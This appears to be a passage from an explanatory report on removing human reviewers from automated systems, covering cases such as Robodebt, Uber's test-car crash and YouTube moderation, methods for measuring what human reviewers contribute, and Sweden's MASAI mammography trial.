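Australia made almost the same mistake on a larger scale. Centrelink, the agency that pays social security benefits, calculates most of them every fortnight, while the tax office records annual income. Centrelink staff used to investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year between the two sets of records, and they could ask an employer for details. In 2016 the government automated the process under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The system sent as many as 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find payslips that could be several years old. If they didn't, the system spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

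Several checks disappeared at once. Staff no longer judged which mismatches were serious enough to pursue or routinely contacted employers. Recipients also reported that the system counted the same job twice when one record used the employer's trading name and the other used its company name. A clerk comparing both records could often have spotted this.

When the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars of this.

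The debts were unlawful because the policy relied on averaging people's annual income. Social security law required Centrelink to use a person's income in each fortnight, which an annual average doesn't prove unless earnings were steady. According to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), government lawyers had pointed out the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. Centrelink staff had sometimes used averaging too, and a debt they based only on an average would have been just as unlawful as one calculated by the computer.

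Removing the staff changed how many people the policy could reach. At 20,000 investigations a year, Centrelink would have needed more than 21 years to get through 433,000 people. The old process was slow because it depended on people, and that slowness limited the damage from a bad rule. Nobody planning the automation would have listed slowness as something the staff contributed, since the aim was to make the process faster.

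People noticed the error early. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, also warned senior managers that year. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court and stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later began repaying the money. Measuring how often staff corrected the computer would have been useful in 2016, but the government ignored better evidence than this would have provided.

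Centrelink has since begun using payroll data that employers send each payday, which removes the main reason for averaging income and doesn't require hiring a reviewer for every case. In both benefit systems, the most effective remedy was correct income data and a lawful rule, with people available to handle disputes.

### Uber's second test-car operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One Uber employee was in the car to take over if necessary. Until the previous autumn, Uber's test cars had carried two employees, one at the wheel and one with a laptop who labelled events and recorded how the system performed.

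After the crash, Uber told the news site CityLab that it had tested the change and found that it could make the second employee's notes later from the car's logs. Uber had therefore checked only the task in the job description. A second person in the car could also watch the road, keep the driver alert and object if the driver took out a phone.

The NTSB found in its 2019 accident report that a new tablet had made the monitoring simpler, but that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and taken away a safeguard. The remaining operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone, spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak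 risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

Nobody can know whether a second employee would have saved Herzberg, since that person might have been typing at the time. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving, would probably have helped more. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

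When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored both safeguards. It could not have learned much by removing the second operator and watching for trouble. American drivers travel more than 80 million miles for every road death, and Uber's test cars had covered only about two million by the end of 2017, so months without a fatal crash would have been likely even if the change was dangerous. The trial could also have killed someone, unlike a hotel's trial of working without a doorman.

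### YouTube's reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to flag videos that may break its rules, and people decide whether they do. A reviewer can tell, for example, whether footage of an attack comes from a news report or from the attackers. In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many reviewers out of the office, YouTube announced that its software would remove more videos without human review.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
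|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Creators appealed against just under 3% of removals in both periods, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. At least 161,000 of the removals between April and June were mistakes, but the total number of mistakes is uncertain. If removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, the total would be more than 5 million. It is probably well below that, because creators with a good case have more reason to appeal.

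Unlike Uber, YouTube knew what it would lose by having fewer reviewers. It explained in August 2020 that it had to remove either too much or too little as a result, and had chosen to remove too much. It was strictest about child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled. It assigned more people to appeals and mostly did not issue penalties for videos that no person had reviewed. In September, Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that YouTube was returning more decisions to human reviewers.

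The figures therefore reflect two changes, because YouTube had fewer people checking the software and also lowered the threshold at which it removed videos. If YouTube had kept the old threshold, it would have removed fewer harmless videos and missed more harmful ones. The transparency reports don't count harmful videos that stayed up, so they can't show whether YouTube made the right choice. They do show that an appeals process can reveal part of the loss within months. Michigan and Australia also had appeals, but there the accused had to prove their case to an agency that had already accepted the computer's result.

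### How often do employers change their minds?

These seven cases don't show how often such reversals happen, which Bussewitz writes "is hard to know". Several companies have tried to find out by survey, but all of them sell products or services to employers who are worried about the answer.

SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, published the most widely quoted survey in October 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), the research firm Propeller Insights questioned 2,036 employed adults online in June and July, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in Britain. Of the Americans, 19% said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had later asked them back. The figure was 13% in Britain and 16% for the two countries combined.

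The headline on Joshua Hong's article presents this figure as nearly 20% of the American workers *replaced by AI*, but the 19% is a share of all employed Americans in the survey, including those who had not been replaced. To find out how often employers regret a replacement, one would also need to know how many respondents had been replaced by AI and not invited back.

Read correctly, the figure is hard to believe. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19% would be about 30 million people. Hong also quotes the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted 54,836 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. The total is about 176,000. That count misses many small employers and unannounced cuts, but even if everyone in it had been asked back, the true number would have to be about 170 times higher to match SHL's result. Some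 respondents may have been thinking of a changed role or a lost shift, and some may have answered the online questionnaire carelessly. The survey also asked about invitations to return, so it doesn't show how many people went back.

Surveys of managers are more useful because they start from organisations that say they have cut jobs because of AI. Joshua Hong reports that in July 2026, 32% of American hiring managers in such organisations told the recruitment company Robert Half that they had later reinstated the same or similar roles. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) puts the figure at just under one in three for the United States and Canada together. Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*, cites a Careerminds survey with a much higher result. Among organisations that had made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half of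 the roles, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half. Innovative Human Capital reports that the survey was a three-day poll of 600 human-resources leaders who had made layoffs in the past year.

| Survey | What the company that paid for it sells | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHL, June and July 2026 | Tests for assessing employees | 2,036 employed adults in the US and Britain | 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer had asked them back |
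| Robert Half, July 2026 | Recruitment | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs for AI | 32% had reinstated the same or similar roles |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | Workforce-planning tools | 600 human-resources leaders who had made layoffs | 68% of those with AI-led layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the roles |

The Careerminds result is more than twice as high as Robert Half's, though the two surveys asked about roughly the same thing. Careerminds questioned only people who had made recent layoffs, and their companies may have been losing and hiring staff continually. Neither survey checked its answers against payroll records. In 2025, the workforce-data company Visier analysed employment records for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that employers had rehired only about 5% of the people they laid off. That figure covers layoffs for any reason and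 counts only the same people returning, so it excludes cases where a company filled an old role with somebody new.

Forecasts add little to this. Tilo reports that the research company Gartner expects employers to rehire 30% of employees replaced by AI by 2029. According to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026), Gartner also predicted that half the companies that had cut customer service staff because of AI would refill the jobs under new titles by 2027. But only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced headcount because of AI, so even if the prediction comes true, most customer service departments would have had no such cuts to reverse.

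### Why a reversal is a poor measure of a mistake

Employers can bring a role back for reasons unrelated to the value of the person who held it. In Robert Half's survey, 40% of the managers who had reinstated roles said the work needed knowledge or context that AI could not replace, and 38% said it needed more oversight than they had expected. But 39% mentioned growing demand, which the Commonwealth Bank also faced. A company that gets busier may need more people even if its automation works as planned.

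An employer that didn't measure what people did can also remove them by mistake and never rehire, because it has no record of what it lost. Betsy Summers of the research company Forrester told Bussewitz that companies overlook work outside formal job descriptions, such as building trust within a team. If a team loses that trust and slowly gets worse, its managers may blame the market or the remaining staff.

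Rehiring may not restore what was lost, either. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, according to Forrester, which expected companies to quietly reverse half of those layoffs, offshore or at lower pay. Among SHL's respondents whom AI had replaced, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise before they would return and 42% wanted guarantees of job security. Employers could instead hire cheaper people who lack the old staff's experience. A survey would then count the layoffs as reversed, although the knowledge that made the roles valuable had gone.

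The news is an even less reliable guide, because reporters cover removals that fail in an interesting way, and companies that are happy with their automation have little reason to contact a journalist. Suppose 1,000 companies each automate a role and 100 come to regret it. If the press reports 30 of the failures and nine of the 900 successes, 77% of the stories will be about failures, although the true failure rate is 10%.

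There is also some bias towards undercounting reversals. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that companies may keep quiet about them because shareholders had liked the original cuts. Public reversals tend to involve a union, a court, an accident investigator or an unusually frank executive. A mid-sized insurer that quietly rehires six claims clerks will probably not appear in these accounts, and neither will one that never needed them back. To estimate the failure rate, a researcher would need to list removals before their outcomes were known and follow every one.

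## How can a person's contribution be measured before the role is removed?

A person's contribution is the difference between a process's results with them and without them, but an organisation sees only one of the two. If a clerk holds an insurance claim, nobody finds out what would have happened if the software had paid it. Every way of measuring the contribution has to estimate the missing result, and the methods that take the least effort involve the most guesswork.

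### Asking people and watching them work

Interviews and observation are the weakest evidence of how much a person contributes, but they can reveal work that nobody thought to list. For instance, NASA's researchers had to ask air traffic controllers what they did right because the reporting forms had little room for it.

Notes that people write at the time can serve the same purpose. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University who worked with software that flags students at risk of failing. A randomised trial had found that this intensive advising increased the graduation rate by 7%, but not whether the advisers or the software caused the increase. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven universities in the trial to see a significant benefit, so the software alone was an unlikely explanation.

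The advisers had recorded 5,269 meetings and written comments on many of them. The comments mention money problems, personal circumstances and career plans, which the software had no access to. In one example based on a real case, a student couldn't walk far because of a medical condition, so the adviser made a timetable of classes in nearby rooms.

Comments like these show what the advisers knew, but not how much difference that knowledge made. People also tend to leave out things they do without thinking, and may prefer to describe their successes. Someone who watches a hotel doorman hail 30 taxis a day still doesn't know how many guests would have found one themselves. Interviews and observation are therefore most useful at the start, for deciding what to measure.

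### Override logs

An insurer can learn more about a clerk's contribution by recording what the software proposed, what the clerk decided and how the claim turned out. It can then look at the cases where the clerk overrode the software and estimate how often each was right.

Outcomes are essential to measuring a person's contribution. Sinha and Pandey (2026) found this in *Knowing What You Know*, where they analysed six months of records from an accounting platform run by their company, Docyt. The records covered 541,621 occasions on which a bookkeeper checked a category that the AI had assigned to a transaction. Sinha and Pandey scored reviewers' expertise on whether they worked at a sensible speed, behaved consistently and rarely reversed their own decisions. They then checked how many of each reviewer's corrections "survived", meaning no other reviewer overturned them.

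Sinha and Pandey grouped reviewers who rarely reversed themselves by how often their corrections survived, so a gap in survival was inevitable. One group's corrections survived 99.2% of the time and another's 5.2%. But the group with the lower survival rate had the higher expertise score (76.2, against 70.1), and a manager who judged reviewers by their speed and decisiveness would have kept the people whose corrections rarely survived.

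Even if a log of overrides includes outcomes, it doesn't show the errors that a person approved. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A clerk's overrides could all be correct even though the clerk approved the worst mistakes. Someone has to re-examine a random sample of the claims the clerk approved to find these mistakes.

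The decision can also hide the outcome. If a clerk holds a claim and the claimant gives up, the insurer may never learn whether the claim was honest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

A person's contribution is also hard to measure when their action is meant to change the outcome. Suppose students whom advisers send to a tutor get lower grades than others with similar records. The tutoring may be harmful, or the advisers may have correctly picked the students in most trouble. Schechtman and colleagues proved that records of inputs, actions and outcomes can't establish expertise in this situation, because a skilled adviser and an unskilled one can produce identical records.

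### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, an organisation runs an automated system alongside the existing process and records the system's decisions without acting on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's health service that hid the AI's output from clinicians, so that it could not delay a patient's care or bias a radiologist.

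*The silent trial* gives the example of a team that built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. On past data, the model's AUC was 0.90. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The team then ran the model silently on new patients, which exposed no child to a wrong prediction, and the AUC fell to 0.50. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the team corrected for these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

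An insurer could run a fully automatic version of its claims process in shadow, alongside the clerks but without acting on its decisions, and investigate each case in which the two disagreed. This would be a much better test than one on old files, but it can still overstate how well the machine would do without the clerks. If a clerk telephones a claimant to ask for a missing receipt, the shadow system reads the completed file and benefits from the call. Nobody reacts to a shadow decision, so customers don't complain about it and fraudsters don't learn to exploit it. And if the shadow system would have paid a claim that the clerk held, the insurer sees only what happened after the clerk held it.

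### Assigning cases at random

The most direct method is to randomly choose which claims a clerk reviews and let the software's decision stand on the rest. With enough claims, the two groups will be alike on average, so a difference in their results is due to the review. The difference includes the effects of telephone calls and other unrecorded work, as long as the clerk does that work only on the reviewed claims.

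In some jobs, law or ethics rules out leaving any decision to the machine. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to partly evaluate the machine even then. In their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to demand cash bail from people who had been arrested or release them on a promise to return. The trial randomized whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation, but the judge always made the decision.

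When the judge demanded bail, the researchers can't observe how the person would have behaved without it, which is known as the selective labels problem. However, the share of all arrestees who would have behaved well without bail is the same on average in the cases decided with and without the algorithm, so it cancels out when the researchers compare the judge's error rates in the two groups. Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder. The researchers know how everyone the judge released behaved, whatever the algorithm recommended. But when the judge demanded bail and the algorithm would have released the person, they have to consider every possible outcome, which gives a range instead of a single figure.

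In the interim data, which covered 1,891 hearings, seeing the algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The range of estimates for the algorithm alone was narrow enough to show that it would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mostly because it would have demanded bail from more people who didn't need it. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The two studies used different methods and outcomes, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a court would take a considerable risk by relying on either one to decide about its own judges.

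Random assignment of cases has a weakness of its own, because people carry habits from one case to the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate the effect of a tool into parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

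Suppose a tool prevents six errors per 100 claims when clerks first use it, but after six months they skim more and make four extra errors. The net benefit is then two fewer errors per 100 claims. A trial that switches the tool on and off from claim to claim can't separate these effects, because a clerk who has begun to skim may do so on every claim, whether the tool is on or off.

Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning people instead of cases. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it reveals any change in unaided skill. The Polish colonoscopy study lacked this comparison. But such a trial needs many more people to give a precise answer.

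A trial that compares reviewed claims with unreviewed ones has a similar problem. A clerk who reviews half of the claims has twice as long for each, and may do better than in the normal job.

### Does the expert know something the model does not?

When an organisation has only past records, a test described in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) can still detect whether an expert knows something useful that is missing from a model's inputs.

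1. Collect past cases with the model's inputs, the expert's judgement and the outcome.
2. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgements, then count the errors across all pairs.
4. Repeat this many times. If the swapped versions almost always contain more errors than the real one, the expert was distinguishing between cases that looked the same to the model.

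Suppose two patients have the same test results. A doctor admits the first, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the second, who turns out to be fine. Swapping the judgements would make both wrong.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made the results worse in 42 pairs, better in two and no different in the rest. If the doctors had known nothing useful beyond the nine facts, the 44 pairs that changed should have split about evenly between worse and better. Doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

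The doctors sent home about 1% of the patients who needed to be in hospital, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have sent home 27% of them. Accuracy alone would have favored the rule, which would have been right for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors.

The test shows that useful knowledge exists but doesn't measure its value. It also doesn't prove that the hospital needs a doctor to supply that knowledge, since adding a question about blood thinners to the score might capture much of it. The test works badly when a model reads images or whole case files, because hardly any two cases will be alike.

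*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) deals with that last problem by grouping cases that no model in a set can tell apart, even if their inputs differ. In one test, eight leading algorithms and three radiologists checked 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But on the 148 X-rays (29.6%) where every algorithm reported a collapse, the radiologists could partly distinguish real cases from false alarms.

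The published percentages imply that 106 of those 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106. Replacing the algorithms' answers with this radiologist's would have produced just one more correct diagnosis, and would have done more harm than good if missing a collapsed lung is worse than raising a false alarm. The radiologist's readings plainly added information to the algorithms' answers, but hardly enough to justify a different decision.

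### When knowledge changes nothing

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turned this distinction into a measure. They proved that a reviewer's knowledge has value for a decision only if it can change the action. Their formula is

value of review = average of [*V*(*b*) − *R*(*b*)]

Here *b* is the estimated probability after the reviewer answers, *V*(*b*) is the expected reward from the best action at that probability, and *R*(*b*) is the expected reward from the action the model alone would have chosen. The average weights each answer the reviewer might give by how likely it is. If the model's action is still the best whatever the reviewer answers, *V* and *R* are always equal and the review is worth nothing. Economists have long known versions of this result, but Shah and colleagues use it to audit human reviewers.

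Suppose paying a fraudulent claim costs an insurer 1,000 and holding an honest one costs 200. If the probability of fraud is *p*, paying costs 1,000 × *p* on average and holding costs 200 × (1 − *p*), so holding costs less when *p* is above 1/6. A reviewer flags 60% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones.

Take a claim that the model gives a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Without a review, the insurer should pay. The probability of a flag is

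0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15,

and a flag raises the chance of fraud to 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%. Paying would then cost 400 on average and holding would cost 120, so holding saves 280. If there is no flag, the insurer pays as it would have done anyway. The review is therefore worth 0.15 × 280 = 42 per claim.

If the model's estimate for a claim is 2%, a flag from the reviewer raises it only to about 11%. That is still below 1/6, so the insurer should pay whether or not the reviewer flags the claim. The review is therefore worth nothing here, although the reviewer is just as skilled as before.

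| Model's estimate of fraud | After a flag | After no flag | Value of review per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 42 |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 64 |
| 50% | 86% | 31% | 0 |

At 20%, the insurer would hold the claim if there were no review, so the review's value comes from the claims that the reviewer doesn't flag, which the insurer can now pay. At 50%, the insurer should hold the claim whatever the reviewer says.

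These figures assume that the insurer responds sensibly to a flag. If it automatically held every flagged claim, it would lose 7.6 per claim by reviewing the 2% claims, because so many of the flagged claims would be honest.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using one AI model and five radiologists who looked for five conditions. For each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, the majority view of the other four radiologists served as the correct answer. The researchers then varied the weight given to each of the two kinds of error, which changed how sure a doctor would need to be before treating a patient.

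| Probability above which to treat | Average correlation between the radiologist's added knowledge and its decision value | Strongest disagreements with no decision value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +0.48 | 11.2% |
| 1/6 | −0.05 | 28.3% |
| 5/6 | −0.11 | 97.4% |

Every row used the same radiologists, model and images. At a threshold of 5/6, the radiologists' answers never changed the best action in 18 of the 25 combinations, so the correlation in the last row comes from the other seven. The last column covers the 10% of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most. A hospital with a threshold of 5/6 that sent those cases for review would have wasted nearly all of the effort.

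The experiment used existing readings and invented costs, so it doesn't show that the method would improve care in a working hospital. The method also depends on good probability estimates. When Shah and colleagues skewed the model's estimates in a simulation, the method found value in about half of the cases that had none.

The result also assumes a fixed list of actions, and people in real jobs often think of others. Suppose the clerk can ask for a receipt, which costs 30 and always exposes a fraud. For a flagged claim at 11%, asking is much cheaper than paying or holding, so reviewing the 2% claims becomes worth 8.7 each. A clerk may also notice the same odd invoice on several claims and help the insurer improve its rules. Under the formula, that observation would have no value if it didn't change what happened to those claims.

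### Deciding which cases to review

The same arithmetic shows which claims to send to the reviewer. In the example, the reviewer can change the best action only if the model's estimate is between about 3% and 31%. If each review costs 10, review is worthwhile only between about 5% and 29%. The insurer should therefore set two thresholds, pay claims below the lower one, hold those above the upper one and send the rest to the reviewer.

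*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes how to choose such thresholds when an organisation can review only a limited number of cases. If all errors are equally bad, the best cases to review are those with scores closest to 50%. Each additional review tends to help less than the one before, because the most doubtful cases are reviewed first.

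Their calculations assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that the model's probabilities are right. The second assumption is especially risky because errors the model makes with high confidence never reach a person. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, warns that a score used for routing isn't necessarily a valid measure of confidence.

Sinha and Pandey trained a second program to estimate whether a bookkeeper would accept each of the accounting model's predictions. If people reviewed the 20% of transactions with the lowest scores, the rest would still contain 29.1% of the predictions that needed correcting, compared with 36.3% if the system used the accounting model's own confidence. An organisation that uses thresholds to choose which cases people review should also send them a random sample of the other cases, so that it can estimate how many errors it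 is missing.

An organisation can also measure a person's contribution to separate parts of a single case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits the review of a scientific paper into ten judgements, such as its originality and the strength of its evidence. AI assessments plus three well-chosen human judgements predicted the paper's final score almost as well as all ten human judgements did. The best judgements to request were those that the AI predicted badly and that mattered to the final score. However, another AI extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, so the results might differ if reviewers answered only three questions.

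### One reviewer among several

If several people vote on each case, removing one may reveal little about how much that person contributes. Suppose five reviewers are each right 90% of the time, independently. One reviewer's vote decides the result only when the other four split evenly, which happens in about 5% of cases. A manager who tested removing each reviewer in turn might conclude that none of them mattered and dismiss all five.

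Sinha and Pandey ran into this problem at Docyt, where the model in effect learned from a majority vote of the bookkeepers who had handled similar transactions. They estimated what each bookkeeper contributed by retraining copies of the model without that person's work, in many combinations. The estimates were unrelated to any measure of quality. They were related only to how much work the bookkeeper had done, and only weakly.

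Removing whole groups was more informative. Leaving out the bookkeepers who almost never corrected the model reduced the share of predictions that people accepted by only 0.31 percentage points, so this group added little. An organisation in this position can measure a group's contribution, but to compare individuals it would need a different test, such as having each reviewer decide some cases alone.

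### Rare failures

Some roles exist mainly to prevent disasters that almost never happen, and a trial can easily end before one occurs. If each case has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, the upper limit at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in 100,000, an organisation needs about 300,000 cases without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 cases.

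Planted errors can provide part of the answer sooner. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends using them to measure how many faults a reviewer catches. It also suggests comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's known error rate, because a reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing.

If a clerk catches 60% of planted errors, and a real error would occur once in 100,000 cases and cost 10 million, the clerk prevents an average loss of 60 per case. But if the true error rate could be ten times higher or lower, that average could be anywhere from 6 to 600. Planted errors tend to resemble faults that somebody has already thought of. Planting errors also makes faults more common, which helps people stay alert, so the clerk may catch a smaller share of real errors when they are years apart.

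### Deterrence, trust and change

A clerk may prevent fraud simply because people know that someone reads the claims. None of the methods above measures this well. If the insurer randomly selects which claims to review, a fraudster can't tell whether a claim will be reviewed, so the clerk deters fraud equally in both groups. Suppose 2% of claims are fraudulent while clerks read them, but 5% would be if everyone knew that nobody read them. Both groups in the trial would have 2% fraud, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the increase. To detect it, the insurer would have to stop reviews in whole regions, let customers find out and wait, which could be expensive if the clerks had been deterring fraud.

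Trust is similarly hard to measure, because customers respond to what they believe about the whole company. A trial can measure trust only if customers know whether a person reviews their claims and the insurer follows them long enough to see whether they renew their policies. Even then, the insurer would need a separate comparison to tell whether customers valued better decisions or just the idea of a person being there.

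A measurement also applies only to the conditions in which it was made. A clerk may add little in a quiet year but a great deal after a flood that produces claims unlike any the software has processed. Location matters too. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* quotes a specialist who warns that an AI tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

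Finally, the software keeps changing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that better benchmark scores show what a model can do alone, while the value of assistance depends on what the model and the person know together. Suppose an upgrade lets the insurer's model divide the claims it used to put at 10% into some at 1% and others at 50%. The reviewer's flags were worth 42 per claim before the upgrade. If the reviewer is exactly as good as before within each new group, the flags are now worth nothing, because no flag changes the best action in either group. If the upgrade had improved the model only on other claims, the flags would still be worth 42.

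The insurer would therefore have to repeat its measurements after each major upgrade. At 1,000 claims a day, collecting 300,000 cases takes about ten months, and by then the insurer may already have replaced the model it was testing.

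## How has removal been tested or staged, and where did people stay?

Some organisations collect evidence before removing people, or remove them in steps small enough to reverse. The largest such test was in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the national breast-screening programme.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two processes between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard process, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

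The trial therefore removed the second radiologist's reading from about 92% of the examinations in the AI group. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and two looked at those most likely to show cancer. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and they made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for tests. They could see the AI's risk score from the start but were told to read the images before switching on its marks. The software failed on 342 examinations, which went through the standard process instead.

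The first results in the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The rate of interval cancers (those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one) comes from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
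|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

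The researchers had decided beforehand that the new process would pass if they could show that its rate of interval cancers was less than 20% above the standard rate. Gommers and colleagues found that the rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The process therefore passed, though the apparent improvement could be due to chance. Interval cancers affect fewer than two women in 1,000, so the researchers needed about 100,000 participants and at least two years of follow-up to rule out a 20% increase.

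These results are a good reason to prefer the new process, but they don't isolate what the second radiologist contributed. Earlier research had suggested that a second reader finds about 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. The AI group lost most of its second readings and still found 1.4 more per 1,000, so the AI apparently more than made up for the loss. Two radiologists with AI might have found even more, but the trial had no such group, so it can't show how many cancers, if any, the programme missed by dropping most second readings.

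The remaining radiologists used their own judgment rather than just approving the AI's scores. The AI gave 3,800 women the top score of 10, but radiologists called back only 1,110 women in the whole AI group. Automatically calling back everyone with a score of 10 would have produced more than 3,000 false alarms instead of 772. The AI also flagged the riskiest 1.2% of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they did so in only 38.9% of cases. An automatic system could use a stricter cut-off, though, so these figures don't show how well the best possible system would do without a radiologist.

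Radiologists called back 169 of those 1,110 women because of symptoms the women had reported. Software that analysed only the images would not have had that information. The programme could adopt a simple rule to recall every woman who reported certain symptoms, but someone would have to realise that the rule was needed.

The trial's radiologists also stayed in practice at working without AI, because they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. The results may not hold for radiologists who have used AI for every examination for ten years. Switching between groups could have distorted the comparison too, because if using AI made the radiologists less careful without it, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy study, the standard process would look worse than it was before they used AI.

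Hernström and colleagues found more cancers of most types with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 in the standard group), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a screening programme should keep checking results like this after it adopts the new process.

The software has also changed since the trial. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. A programme using the newer version would therefore send more of these cancers to two radiologists. The share of interval cancers with the top score hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%), so the upgrade may do little for the cancers that radiologists tend to miss.

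Other researchers have studied giving radiologists a smaller role. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD in which AI with one radiologist found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse. But AI worked alone only in the first reading, and radiologists still discussed the flagged cases before calling anyone back. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a plan in which no radiologist would read low-risk examinations. It would cut the reading of ordinary mammograms by 62.1%, compared with 44% in MASAI, but more women would be called back. Its designers wanted further research on safety and the law before anyone excluded radiologists from those examinations.

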